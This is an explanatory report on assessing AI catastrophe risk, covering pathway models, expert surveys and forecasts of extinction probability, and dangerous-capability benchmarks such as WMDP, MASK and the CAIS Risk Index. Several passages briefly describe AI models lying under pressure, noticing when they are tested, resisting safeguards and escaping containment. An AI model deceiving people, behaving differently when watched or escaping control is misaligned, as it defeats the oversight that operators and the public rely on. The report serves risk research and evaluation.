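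The alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has probabilities that depend on the variables leading into it. It can directly represent the link between unintended goals and failed containment, and an assessor can update it with new test results. However, it can require many inputs, since a yes-or-no variable that depends on ten others of the same kind has 1,024 combinations to consider. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it is poorly suited to modelling a contest in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

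The workshop's list of open problems includes several that apply to almost any pathway model.

Most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Five inputs have ten possible pairings and ten inputs have forty-five, so modelling such links properly soon becomes unmanageable, which is a good argument for risk models with few inputs.

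Nobody can model every scenario, so the total risk from the modelled scenarios is often best read as a lower limit. Researchers can still use a lower limit to work out which countermeasure would help most, but they need an upper limit to show that a system is safe enough to release.

Most models describe one attack against one set of defences, although attackers and defenders adapt within weeks or even hours. Participants generally wanted models to be revised when new evidence appears, such as a much more capable AI system or an unfamiliar kind of attack, and not only on a fixed schedule. They also worried that the people who build these models have too few resources to keep up.

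Nobody can check a model of an unprecedented catastrophe against past cases, but developers can test parts of it, for example by measuring how much further novices get with a hacking task when they have access to an AI model.

Participants largely agreed that the field should build several models and compare them. Two models' damage estimates may differ by a factor of ten while both rank the same safeguard first, which is enough for someone deciding which safeguard to fund. Some participants were sceptical of very detailed models. Such models need a lot of data, and where there is none, a model that multiplies forty guesses together can look more scientific than one that multiplies four.

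### Checking a pathway

An assessor who receives a finished pathway should first look for other ways to reach the same outcome. If a tree for loss of control covers only a system that escapes, the assessor can ask what happens if somebody steals the system, if the company releases it deliberately, or if it never leaves but people come to depend on it. The hazard lists from the previous step can help, as can a role-play with people who have not seen the tree, since players who want to win have little reason to keep to its branches.

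Safeguards often fail together because they depend on the same thing. Suppose a company has three safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If they are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But if all three rely on the same AI monitor, and one time in 50 the monitor misses the problem and all three fail, the chance of losing them all is about one in 50, or 20 times as high. Each safeguard can still fail only one time in ten overall. Assessors can look for these links by listing the software, staff, suppliers and power sources each safeguard needs and marking any that appear more than once.

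Assumptions about human response get the least testing, perhaps because they look like common sense. A tree may include "operators shut the system down" with a probability of 0.9 and no explanation. For that to happen, somebody has to notice the problem, believe it is real, have the authority to act, and act in time, possibly while colleagues point out how much a shutdown would cost. The company can test part of this with an unannounced drill, and the assessor should ask when it last held one and how long the shutdown took.

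A response can also cause harm, which adds another branch to the tree. In the scenario that Smith and colleagues ran, the players had to advise a president before anyone knew who was behind the cyberattack. If they had blamed the wrong country and recommended retaliation, the retaliation might have done the worst harm, and a tree that ended with "government responds" would have left it out. Jackson and colleagues suggest keeping a register of every assumption in a model, with the evidence for it and the modellers' confidence in it. Assumptions about what people will do should go near the top, with a note of who has agreed to do it and whether they have practised.

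## Estimating how likely a catastrophe is

Nearly every published estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe comes from asking people for their opinion. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction range from well below 1% to 10% or more, and they depend heavily on who answers and on the exact wording of the question.

### Ten methods and their weaknesses

In a CSER review, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) gathered 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and informally graded ten methods of producing such estimates on four criteria. These were rigour (how well a method uses the little evidence available), uncertainty (how well it deals with doubt about the answer), accessibility (how easily a small research group can apply it) and utility (how much it helps decision-makers).

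| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
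| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Surveys that give some people more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The easiest methods can give almost any answer. The "doomsday argument", for example, treats a person alive today as a random pick from everyone who will ever live, and infers that humanity is probably not near the start of its history. One version puts the chance of extinction within 5,100 years below 2.5%, while another puts the chance within a century at 20%. Estimates from simple models can vary just as widely. Two sets of researchers estimated the chance that influenza research would cause a pandemic, using the same model, which combines the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance of a biosecurity failure. Their estimates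 differed by a factor of more than ten million.

About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion without a specific model or data behind it. One such opinion comes from Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics. Stern assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year because he needed a figure for how much weight to give future generations. This compounds to about 9.5% over a century, and people have since quoted it as if he had set out to measure the risk. Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice*, a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a century, is a more considered judgement, but still one person's. Bates put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay written for a prize competition.

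Beard and colleagues' main criticism was that researchers used the methods carelessly. A few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, yet few of those who published estimates reported having done any. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change offers a better model, using one set of words for how likely something is and another for how confident it is in that judgement, so that readers can tell a well-supported estimate of 10% from a guess of 10%.

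The review recommended wider use of structured elicitation, especially for AI, where unstructured surveys were the norm. How an interviewer asks the questions can greatly affect the answers. When David Manheim, who studies biological risks, asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they tended to dismiss the idea. He then asked what fundamental reason ruled it out, and what properties such a disease would need. After that, only one expert still called it impossible, and that expert now gave a reason others could dispute, namely that public health services would always stop such a disease.

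### Baum's reply

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute responded in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). His first point was that nobody can estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe without also studying its severity. The probability of a nuclear war is one quantity, and the probability that the war would end civilisation is another:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(event) × P(harm exceeds the threshold | event)

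If a war has a 20% chance of happening this century and a 5% chance of ending civilisation if it does (both numbers invented), the chance that it happens and ends civilisation is 1%. Beard and colleagues set their threshold for existential risk at the collapse of civilisation, but most of the studies they reviewed covered only the chance of the event happening. Baum argued that, by Beard and colleagues' definition, those studies had not estimated existential risk at all.

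He also found that methods that scored well on quality scored badly on accessibility, and vice versa. He concluded that good estimates are hard to produce, so assessors should first ask whether a decision depends on having one. A precaution with no drawbacks, for example, is worth taking whatever the size of the risk.

Beard and colleagues, in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), accepted the trade-off between rigour and accessibility but thought the field could improve a lot on both. They also warned that terms such as "existential catastrophe" can carry moral as well as factual judgements. Baum's point about severity matters more for reading the AI surveys, because people regularly compare figures that use very different thresholds.

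### What surveys have found about extinction

FHI's 2008 survey shows how much an estimate can depend on the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked attendees at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks to estimate the chance that various hazards would kill at least a million people, kill at least a billion, or cause human extinction before 2100. The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%. For superintelligent AI, the medians were 10% for a million deaths, 5% for a billion and 5% for extinction. For a natural pandemic, they were 60%, 5% and 0.05%.

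By these estimates, a disaster that killed a million people was twice as likely as extinction in the case of AI, and 1,200 times as likely in the case of a natural pandemic. There is no general rule for converting the probability of such a disaster into the probability of extinction. Sandberg and Bostrom said that readers should take the results "with a grain of salt". The respondents were attending a conference on catastrophic risks in Oxford, and people who attend such conferences have usually already decided that the subject is important.

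AI Impacts has used much larger samples. Its 2023 survey, led by Katja Grace, had 2,778 respondents who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. In one question, AI Impacts asked them to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to say how good or bad the long-run effect would be. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, and the mean was 9%. The question had no deadline, so the 5% does not apply to a specific period such as a year or this century.

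Some respondents got other versions of the question. The median estimate was 5% among those asked how likely AI advances were to cause extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 10% among those asked how likely this was to happen *because people could not control the AI*. The second outcome is only one way of bringing about the first, so it cannot be more likely. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made the same mistake about Poland in 1982. The inconsistency suggests that many AI researchers do not have a settled figure in mind. Only about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply than others, or less likely.

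Averages cause trouble as well. If nine people estimate a risk at 1% and a tenth puts it at 91%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10%. Neither is wrong, but they describe different things, and Bates argues that means mislead when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. Medians have a defect of their own, which Beard and colleagues point out. Suppose three experts estimate the chance of superintelligence, and then the chance that it would kill everyone:

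| Expert | Superintelligence | Extinction if it arrives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| B | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 50% | 5% |

The median of the last column is 5%, but multiplying the medians of the first two columns gives 50% × 20%, or 10%. An assessor who multiplies survey medians for the steps in a pathway can double the estimated risk without noticing.

### The persuasion tournament

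The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on surveys by making people defend their answers. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Others were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting elections, wars and similar events. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams, and could earn money for persuading others.

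The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, compared with 0.38% for the superforecasters. The experts disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter of them put the chance at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

If the risk were the same every year, the experts' median would come to about 1 in 2,600 a year and the superforecasters' to about 1 in 20,000. The real risk is unlikely to be constant, but the conversion makes it easier to compare forecasts with different deadlines.

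Months of argument changed few minds. In a later study, the institute found that many of the disagreements came from basic differences in worldview that extended well beyond AI. This suggests that the gap is not due to one side having missed a fact that the other could supply.

In 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of 339 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry who answer questions every month for three years. Most questions are about the progress and effects of AI and have dates by which people can check the answers. One of the first offered three scenarios for 2030. In the fastest, AI outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would eventually say this scenario had come closest to reality. The panel will produce a far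 better record of who understands AI progress than the tournament could, but it mostly measures progress, not catastrophe.

### The 2026 Delphi study

Alexander Saeri, Jess Graham, Michael Noetel and colleagues at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland have now done the sort of study that Beard and colleagues wanted. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports how 272 experts from 37 countries assessed the 24 risks in the current edition of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Participants needed at least two years' relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Just under half of those who gave an employer worked at universities, and nine people worked at frontier AI companies.

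The first round took place in September 2025. For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how much harm they expected over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and one in which companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". In October and November they saw charts of the group's answers and one another's anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers. The survey form already contained each person's earlier answers, which saved time but probably made people less likely to change them. About 79% of the experts completed all three rounds.

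Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities (such as skill at deception or weapons design) and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Concentration of power came next at 18.0%, then misaligned AI at about 17% and competition between developers at 16.6%. With pragmatic measures in place, all 24 risks were still at 5% or more, and five were still above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

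The estimate for competition between developers fell the most in proportion, from nearly 17% to 7%. Saeri and colleagues caution that their design cannot show whether governments could deal with this competition with little effort. They never specified the pragmatic measures, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary standards and another an international treaty.

The count of 18 is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for false information, one of the 18, runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, and a slightly different definition of catastrophe could change whether several risks are counted. The top five risks are nearly tied, all scoring between 3.44 and 3.49 on the five-point severity scale.

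### What the panel meant by a catastrophe

In this study, a catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Humanity would survive a disaster that killed a million people, about one in 8,000 of the world's population. The study does not give a probability of extinction.

The financial threshold is even easier to reach. Hurricane Katrina, which did roughly $125 billion of damage in 2005, would qualify on cost alone. One participant doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the losses from biased AI decisions below $20 billion a year. If such losses are added up over the five years, they reach $100 billion without any single dramatic event. The scale also covers continent-wide power failures, the abolition of rights and "global democratic collapse", which may be far worse or far less bad than a million deaths, depending on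 how long they last. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the same level may not be equally severe for different types of harm.

Another participant asked whether the panel was supposed to estimate all the harm AI does or only the extra harm compared with a world without it. The example was a formula doctors use to estimate kidney function. It can work less well for some groups of patients, who may then die waiting for a transplant, but without the formula the same patients might get no test at all. Experts who answered this question differently would give different probabilities even if they agreed on every fact.

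The table sets the main exercises side by side. Comparing the last column without the third would be a mistake.

| Exercise | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI survey, 2008 | People at a conference on catastrophic risks | Extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100 | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines surpass people at every task | Median 5%, mean 9% |
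| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI experts and superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Medians 3% and 0.38% |
| Longitudinal panel, from 2025 | 339 experts | Share of the panel that will say very fast AI progress came closest to reality by 2030 | Average 23% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2025 | 272 experts, each on their own subjects | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm by 2030 | Means of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

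Participants in the tournament also estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, with a threshold of about 800 million deaths. Their estimates for AI ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The Delphi figures are at least dozens of times higher. Some of the difference must come from the Delphi study's threshold, which was 800 times lower, and some probably comes from the choice of people. The Delphi experts were specialists in AI risk, not practised forecasters, and people who have spent years studying a danger tend to rate it highly. The experts could also volunteer for the study, and each assessed only the subjects they knew best, so the number of experts per risk varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

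Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but according to Saeri and colleagues it did not influence the analysis. The participation of Ó hÉigeartaigh, Chin, and staff of SaferAI and MIRI limits the study's independence more than the bank's role does, so the panel's agreement with their other work does little to confirm that work.

Experts agreed more about who is exposed and who should act than about the size of the risks. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable groups, and information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. They gave most of the responsibility to governments, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI.

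### Two calculations

A 10% chance over five years is not 2% a year, though it is close. If p is the chance in each year and stays the same, the chance of getting through five years is (1 − p)⁵, so:

(1 − p)⁵ = 0.90, which gives p ≈ 0.021

That is about 2.1% a year, or 210 times the Bureau of Reclamation's usual guideline for the failure of a dam. Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, said in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) that risks at this level would be intolerable in nuclear power and aviation. He is surely right about those industries. But a dam engineer's figure refers to one structure failing in a particular way, while the panel's 10% rests on opinion and covers deaths, money and lost rights together. The panel's estimate is a good reason to investigate further, but it is a weak basis for claiming that AI is 210 times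 too dangerous.

The second calculation is one that readers of the study may be tempted to make. If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and they are independent, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.90¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

The calculation that gives an 85% chance of catastrophe by 2030 is invalid because the risks overlap. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". If competition had led the developer to skip a test, the same attack could come under a third heading. An expert who expected one such attack might raise all three estimates.

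If the two largest risks were independent, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − (0.785 × 0.79), or 38%. If every weapons catastrophe were also a dangerous capabilities catastrophe, it would be 21.5%. For the whole list, the panel's averages imply only that the chance of at least one catastrophe is no lower than 21.5%, the largest single figure. They set no useful upper limit. The researchers did not ask for the combined probability, and a future study should, since most people want that number.

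### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not use probabilities of extinction from AI at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they criticise even the persuasion tournament, which they call the best exercise of its kind.

They consider three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic. One is to use past cases, as car insurers do, but no past event closely resembles extinction from AI. Another is to use a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a giant asteroid impact because they have seen thousands of small ones and understand how size relates to frequency, but nothing similar links today's AI to a future loss of control. That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster can back up only with a good track record.

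Their best argument is that a track record cannot show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is one in a million and a forecaster says 1%. When the disaster fails to happen, the penalty is 0.01², or 0.0001. If the same forecaster gives 70% to an election result that does happen, the penalty is 0.3², or 0.09. The forecaster would have to make 900 of the exaggerated disaster forecasts to receive the same total penalty as for that one reasonable forecast.

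Narayanan and Kapoor compared two imaginary forecasters who were both perfect, except that one never gave a probability below 1%. To be 95% sure of telling them apart by Brier score, an evaluator would need about a trillion forecasts. With the logarithmic score, another popular measure, the evaluator would need about a hundred million. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% for an event that then happens, so a cautious forecaster who is unsure has a reason to choose a higher number.

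They suspect the published figures are too high for social reasons as well. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In a field with better feedback, people would soon notice such a bias. Finally, they argue that a democratic government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they can do, and that "experts said 3%" is not an explanation.

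Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating beliefs as probabilities makes people accountable, because others can see who predicts AI progress well. She presents forecasts as an addition to scenarios and other qualitative work. This is a good defence of forecasts about next year's AI models, but it does not answer the argument about small risks, because forecasters can be held accountable in this way only for events that happen often enough to score.

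A better reply is that the argument that nobody can show 3% is right applies equally to 0.001%, and a government that ignores the risk is acting as if the number were close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. That is sensible where such policies exist. But some decisions, such as whether to forbid the release of a dangerous model, have real drawbacks either way, and officials will judge the probability even if they never write it down.

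For those decisions, it often helps to work backwards. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion a year and would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth. The rule breaks even if the chance of the disaster is 0.1% a year:

$10 trillion × 0.001 × 0.1 = $1 billion

An official then only has to decide whether the chance is above or below 0.1%. If every credible estimate falls on the same side, the experts' disagreement does not affect the decision. If the estimates fall on both sides, the official should say so and explain the choice, which also meets the demand for a public justification. This follows Baum's advice to estimate a risk only as precisely as the decision requires.

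Some uses require only a rough ranking of the risks, not their probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* supplied the severity figures for *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks. The study found no clear relation between the risks that companies acknowledged and those the experts considered most severe. With the experts' estimates for the pragmatic scenario, the rank correlation was −0.26 (95% confidence interval −0.65 to 0.20). That finding could hold even if all the experts' probabilities were three times too high, provided their order was about right.

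Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that nobody should put a survey median into a cost-benefit formula and treat the output as a measurement. Their title overstates their argument, though, because an unreliable estimate can still show whether a decision holds under every plausible assumption.

### Whose record is better?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts and the superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. The tournament therefore gives no general reason to trust one group's estimate of extinction risk over the other's.

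Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did worse. Participants had forecast AI's scores on three benchmarks and whether it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI won gold in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across all four questions, the superforecasters had given the actual outcome an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

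More recent forecasts show the same tendency. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had passed that by July. Todd himself had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

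Some forecasts, however, have been accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and underestimating is the more worrying error for a risk assessor. By contrast, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

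So people who expected fast progress have the better record on AI, provided they expected somewhat less than *AI 2027* forecast. That doesn't mean they are right about catastrophe, because a forecast of catastrophe combines at least two judgements, one about when very capable AI will arrive and one about what it will do. Suppose a sceptic gives a 20% chance to superhuman AI by 2030 and a 5% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, for a total of 1%. A pessimist agrees about the date but puts the second figure at 50%, for a total of 10%. If events persuade both that superhuman AI by 2030 is 80% likely, their totals rise to 4% and 40%. Both should be more worried, but their estimates still differ by a factor of ten.

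If the superforecasters reached their 0.38% estimate partly by assuming slow progress, it should probably be higher, but their record on benchmarks doesn't show whether they were wrong to think people would keep control. The tournament's main questions also ran to 2100, and Beard and colleagues note that superforecasters' advantage shrinks considerably on questions more than a year ahead.

AI systems may soon do much of this work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best of them are now about as accurate as superforecasters on ordinary questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that a team of human superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so cheap AI forecasts would let an assessor get a figure for every step of a pathway. But researchers still have to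 find out how quickly that accuracy falls on less ordinary questions. Pathway models consist mostly of these, including conditional questions such as how likely containment is to fail if a system has unintended goals.

Forecasters could build a more relevant track record by predicting near misses. Beard and colleagues suggest this for prediction markets, with examples such as a large asteroid passing inside the Moon's orbit or a terrorist group detonating a nuclear weapon. For AI, forecasters might predict whether an agent will escape its developer's control for more than a week by a given date, or whether an AI-assisted cyberattack will cut off power to a million people. An assessor who asks forecasters for a probability of catastrophe can also ask them for a dozen forecasts like these, and start checking them within a year.

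## Testing AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour

Some steps in a pathway to catastrophe depend on what AI systems can already do, and evaluators can test that directly instead of asking forecasters. They can give a model a virology exam, put it under pressure to lie, or set it a freelance job and check whether a client would accept the result. CAIS has built several of the best-known tests and averages the scores from some of them into its Risk Index. Test results are some of the strongest evidence in AI risk assessment, but they don't measure how likely harm is.

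### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions for scoring and comparing AI models. Its designers can't directly observe whether a model has, for example, knowledge that would help someone make a weapon, so they write questions that a model with that knowledge should answer better. Specialists check the answers. The designers often keep some or all of the questions secret, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, and a model trained on the answers may simply repeat them.

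Evaluators give every model the same questions under the same conditions. Software can mark multiple-choice answers, but longer work needs a human marker or another AI model, whose mistakes affect the score. The main result is usually the percentage of questions a model answered correctly.

Readers should allow for guessing and for chance. A model that knows nothing will get about 25% on questions with four options. If another model scores 82% and guesses whenever it doesn't know, the share it really knows is:

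(0.82 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.76

For a score p on a test of n questions, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). A score of 44% has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points either way on 300 questions, and about two on 2,500. Companies often announce leads smaller than the margin of error.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Evaluators distinguish between a model's capability, which is what it can do when someone tries hard to get its best performance, and its propensity, which is what it tends to do in ordinary use. To assess the risk of misuse, they need to know the model's capability and how well its safeguards hold up against a persistent user. When they assess the risk of loss of control, propensity matters as much as capability.

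A capability score is usually a lower limit on what a model can do, since the model may fail only because the evaluators gave it too little time or the wrong tools. A propensity score can overstate or understate how likely a model is to behave dangerously. A contrived scenario may provoke behaviour that would be rare in practice, and a model may behave well only because it has recognised the test.

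### CAIS's main tests

CAIS built all five tests in the table below with partners, most often Scale AI. The later scores for dangerous knowledge come from xAI's own documentation for Grok 4. The later scores for the other tests come from Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* and CAIS's *AISN #76* and *AISN #77*.

| Test | Size | First results | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
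| WMDP, March 2024 | 3,668 multiple-choice questions | GPT-4: 82% on biology, 65% on chemistry, 55% on cybersecurity | Grok 4, August 2025: about 87%, 83% and 79% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, April 2025 | 322 questions | OpenAI's o3: 44%; expert virologists: 22% | Grok 4, August 2025: about 60% on questions without images |
| MASK, March 2025 | More than 1,500 cases | No model clearly honest in even half of the cases | Four models above 80 out of 100 for honesty; 30% of models below 50 |
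| Humanity's Last Exam, January 2025 | 2,500 questions | Best model under 10% | Claude Fable 5, July 2026: 46.8% |
| Remote Labor Index, October 2025 | 240 freelance projects | Best system 2.5% | Claude Fable 5, July 2026: 16.1% |

**WMDP** (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) measures knowledge related to biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking. Publishing questions about how to make weapons would be dangerous, so the designers asked about related knowledge and removed anything too sensitive. WMDP is also meant to test "unlearning", which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. A successful method should lower the WMDP score towards 25%, the score expected from random guessing, without lowering scores on ordinary exams.

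WMDP is most useful for ruling out danger. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses, even with help, is unlikely to guide anyone through making one. Leading models now get most of the biology questions right, so the test can no longer rule out danger from them, and a rise in score from 82% to 87% is little help in judging how dangerous a model is.

**The Virology Capabilities Test** is harder and closer to laboratory work. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, led its development. Each question describes a problem with an experiment, often with a photograph, and the model must pick out every correct statement from a list. o3 scored twice the average of the virologists who took the test, which is impressive because they answered questions in their own specialities and could use the internet. The result is also worrying, because biosecurity specialists had hoped that practical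 knowledge such as troubleshooting was difficult to learn from books. But the test does not measure whether a beginner could follow a model's advice.

AI companies use both tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that one developer's published checks for chemical and biological dangers consisted of four benchmarks, including WMDP and the virology test. Published question sets test a model's knowledge, so a company that relies on them alone has not checked what people could do with the model.

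**MASK** measures honesty separately from accuracy. A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia may be lying or mistaken, and a test of factual accuracy can't show which. MASK therefore puts each question to the model neutrally to find out what it believes, then again in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else, such as acting for a company with a reputation to protect. The second answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the first. Of the 30 models in the original study, the larger ones were generally more accurate but no more honest.

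Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, treats dishonesty as an early sign of loss-of-control risk, because a dishonest model might misstate its abilities or intentions. This is reasonable, though a lie that a company instructs a model to tell is weaker evidence of that risk than one the model tells without being told to.

**Humanity's Last Exam** consists of very hard academic questions in more than a hundred subjects. Reviewers considered a question only if its contributor had shown that several leading models got it wrong, which partly explains the low first scores. Some of the exam's answers are also wrong. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers in chemistry and biology. A review commissioned by the exam's organisers estimated about 18%. At either rate, a perfect score would be a bad sign, because a model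 would have to match the wrong answers to get one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45.5% in July 2026, 1.3 points behind Fable 5. On 2,500 questions, that gap is too small to show which model is better.

The exam also measures overconfidence. Models give a confidence score with each answer, and the designers compare these scores with how often the answers are right. A model with 90% confidence and 40% accuracy has a gap of 50 points, while one with 5% confidence and 5% accuracy has no gap, even though it gets far fewer answers right. Every early model had a calibration error (a kind of average gap) above 70 points. This matters for safety because people have to decide when to rely on a model, and its confidence scores don't help them if they are the same for every answer.

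**The Remote Labor Index** tests whether AI agents can do paid freelance projects in 23 job categories. The projects include animations, product designs and architectural drawings, and took human freelancers about 29 hours on average. Human markers compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

The best score rose from six projects to nearly 40 in eight months, doubling about every three months. It can't keep growing at that rate for long, because three more doublings would take it past 100%. A failed project scores nothing even if it is nearly finished, so many agents could meet the passing standard at about the same time. The index alone provides little evidence about catastrophe, but it is useful for assessing the gradual pathways, in which people hand over more and more work that they later can't take back.

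### The Risk Index

In late 2025 CAIS launched its AI Dashboard, a public website that ranks frontier models on text, vision and risk. CAIS runs the tests itself, which makes the results easier to compare than figures that companies publish about their own models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the risk ranking combined six components at launch:

- **Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set:** how useful a model is to someone asking biology questions whose answers could serve medicine or weapons.
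- **Agent Red Teaming:** how well a model keeps to its rules when people try to make it break them.
- **Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration:** how overconfident it is about difficult academic questions.
- **MASK:** how easily pressure can make it lie.
- **Machiavelli:** whether it deceives or exploits other characters in text-based stories.
- **TextQuests Harm:** how often it chooses harmful actions in text-based adventure games.

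CAIS puts each result on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer, and averages the results without weighting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 33.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the text and vision rankings but came ninth on risk. Both companies have since released newer generations of models, so the ranking is mainly useful as an example of how the index works.

The 33.6 is an average of components with different units, such as a count of lies and a gap between confidence and accuracy, so it has no natural meaning and can't be read as a probability. First place also doesn't mean that a model is safe. According to the same newsletter, Anthropic found in its own audit that Opus 4.5 was somewhat vulnerable to attempts to get round its safeguards and had a tendency to be dishonest and to notice when it was being tested.

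An average can also hide a severe weakness. Suppose two models have these invented scores:

| | Biology | Each of the other five | Average | Worst component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 40 | 35 | 40 |
| Model B | 60 | 30 | 35 | 60 |

Model A scores (10 + 5 × 40) / 6 = 35, and Model B scores (60 + 5 × 30) / 6 = 35. The index would rank them equally, although only Model B would greatly help someone asking dangerous questions about viruses. A health ministry worried about engineered pandemics should prefer Model A, while a law firm that mostly wants honest answers might reasonably prefer Model B.

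Giving every component equal weight is a choice to treat ten points of overconfidence in an exam as just as important as ten points of help with virology. If biology counted double, Model A would score 31 and Model B 39. Even with equal weights, a component has more influence on the ranking if its scores vary more. If all the models score between 30 and 35 on five components but between 10 and 80 on Machiavelli, which tests behaviour in text-based stories, Machiavelli will largely decide the ranking.

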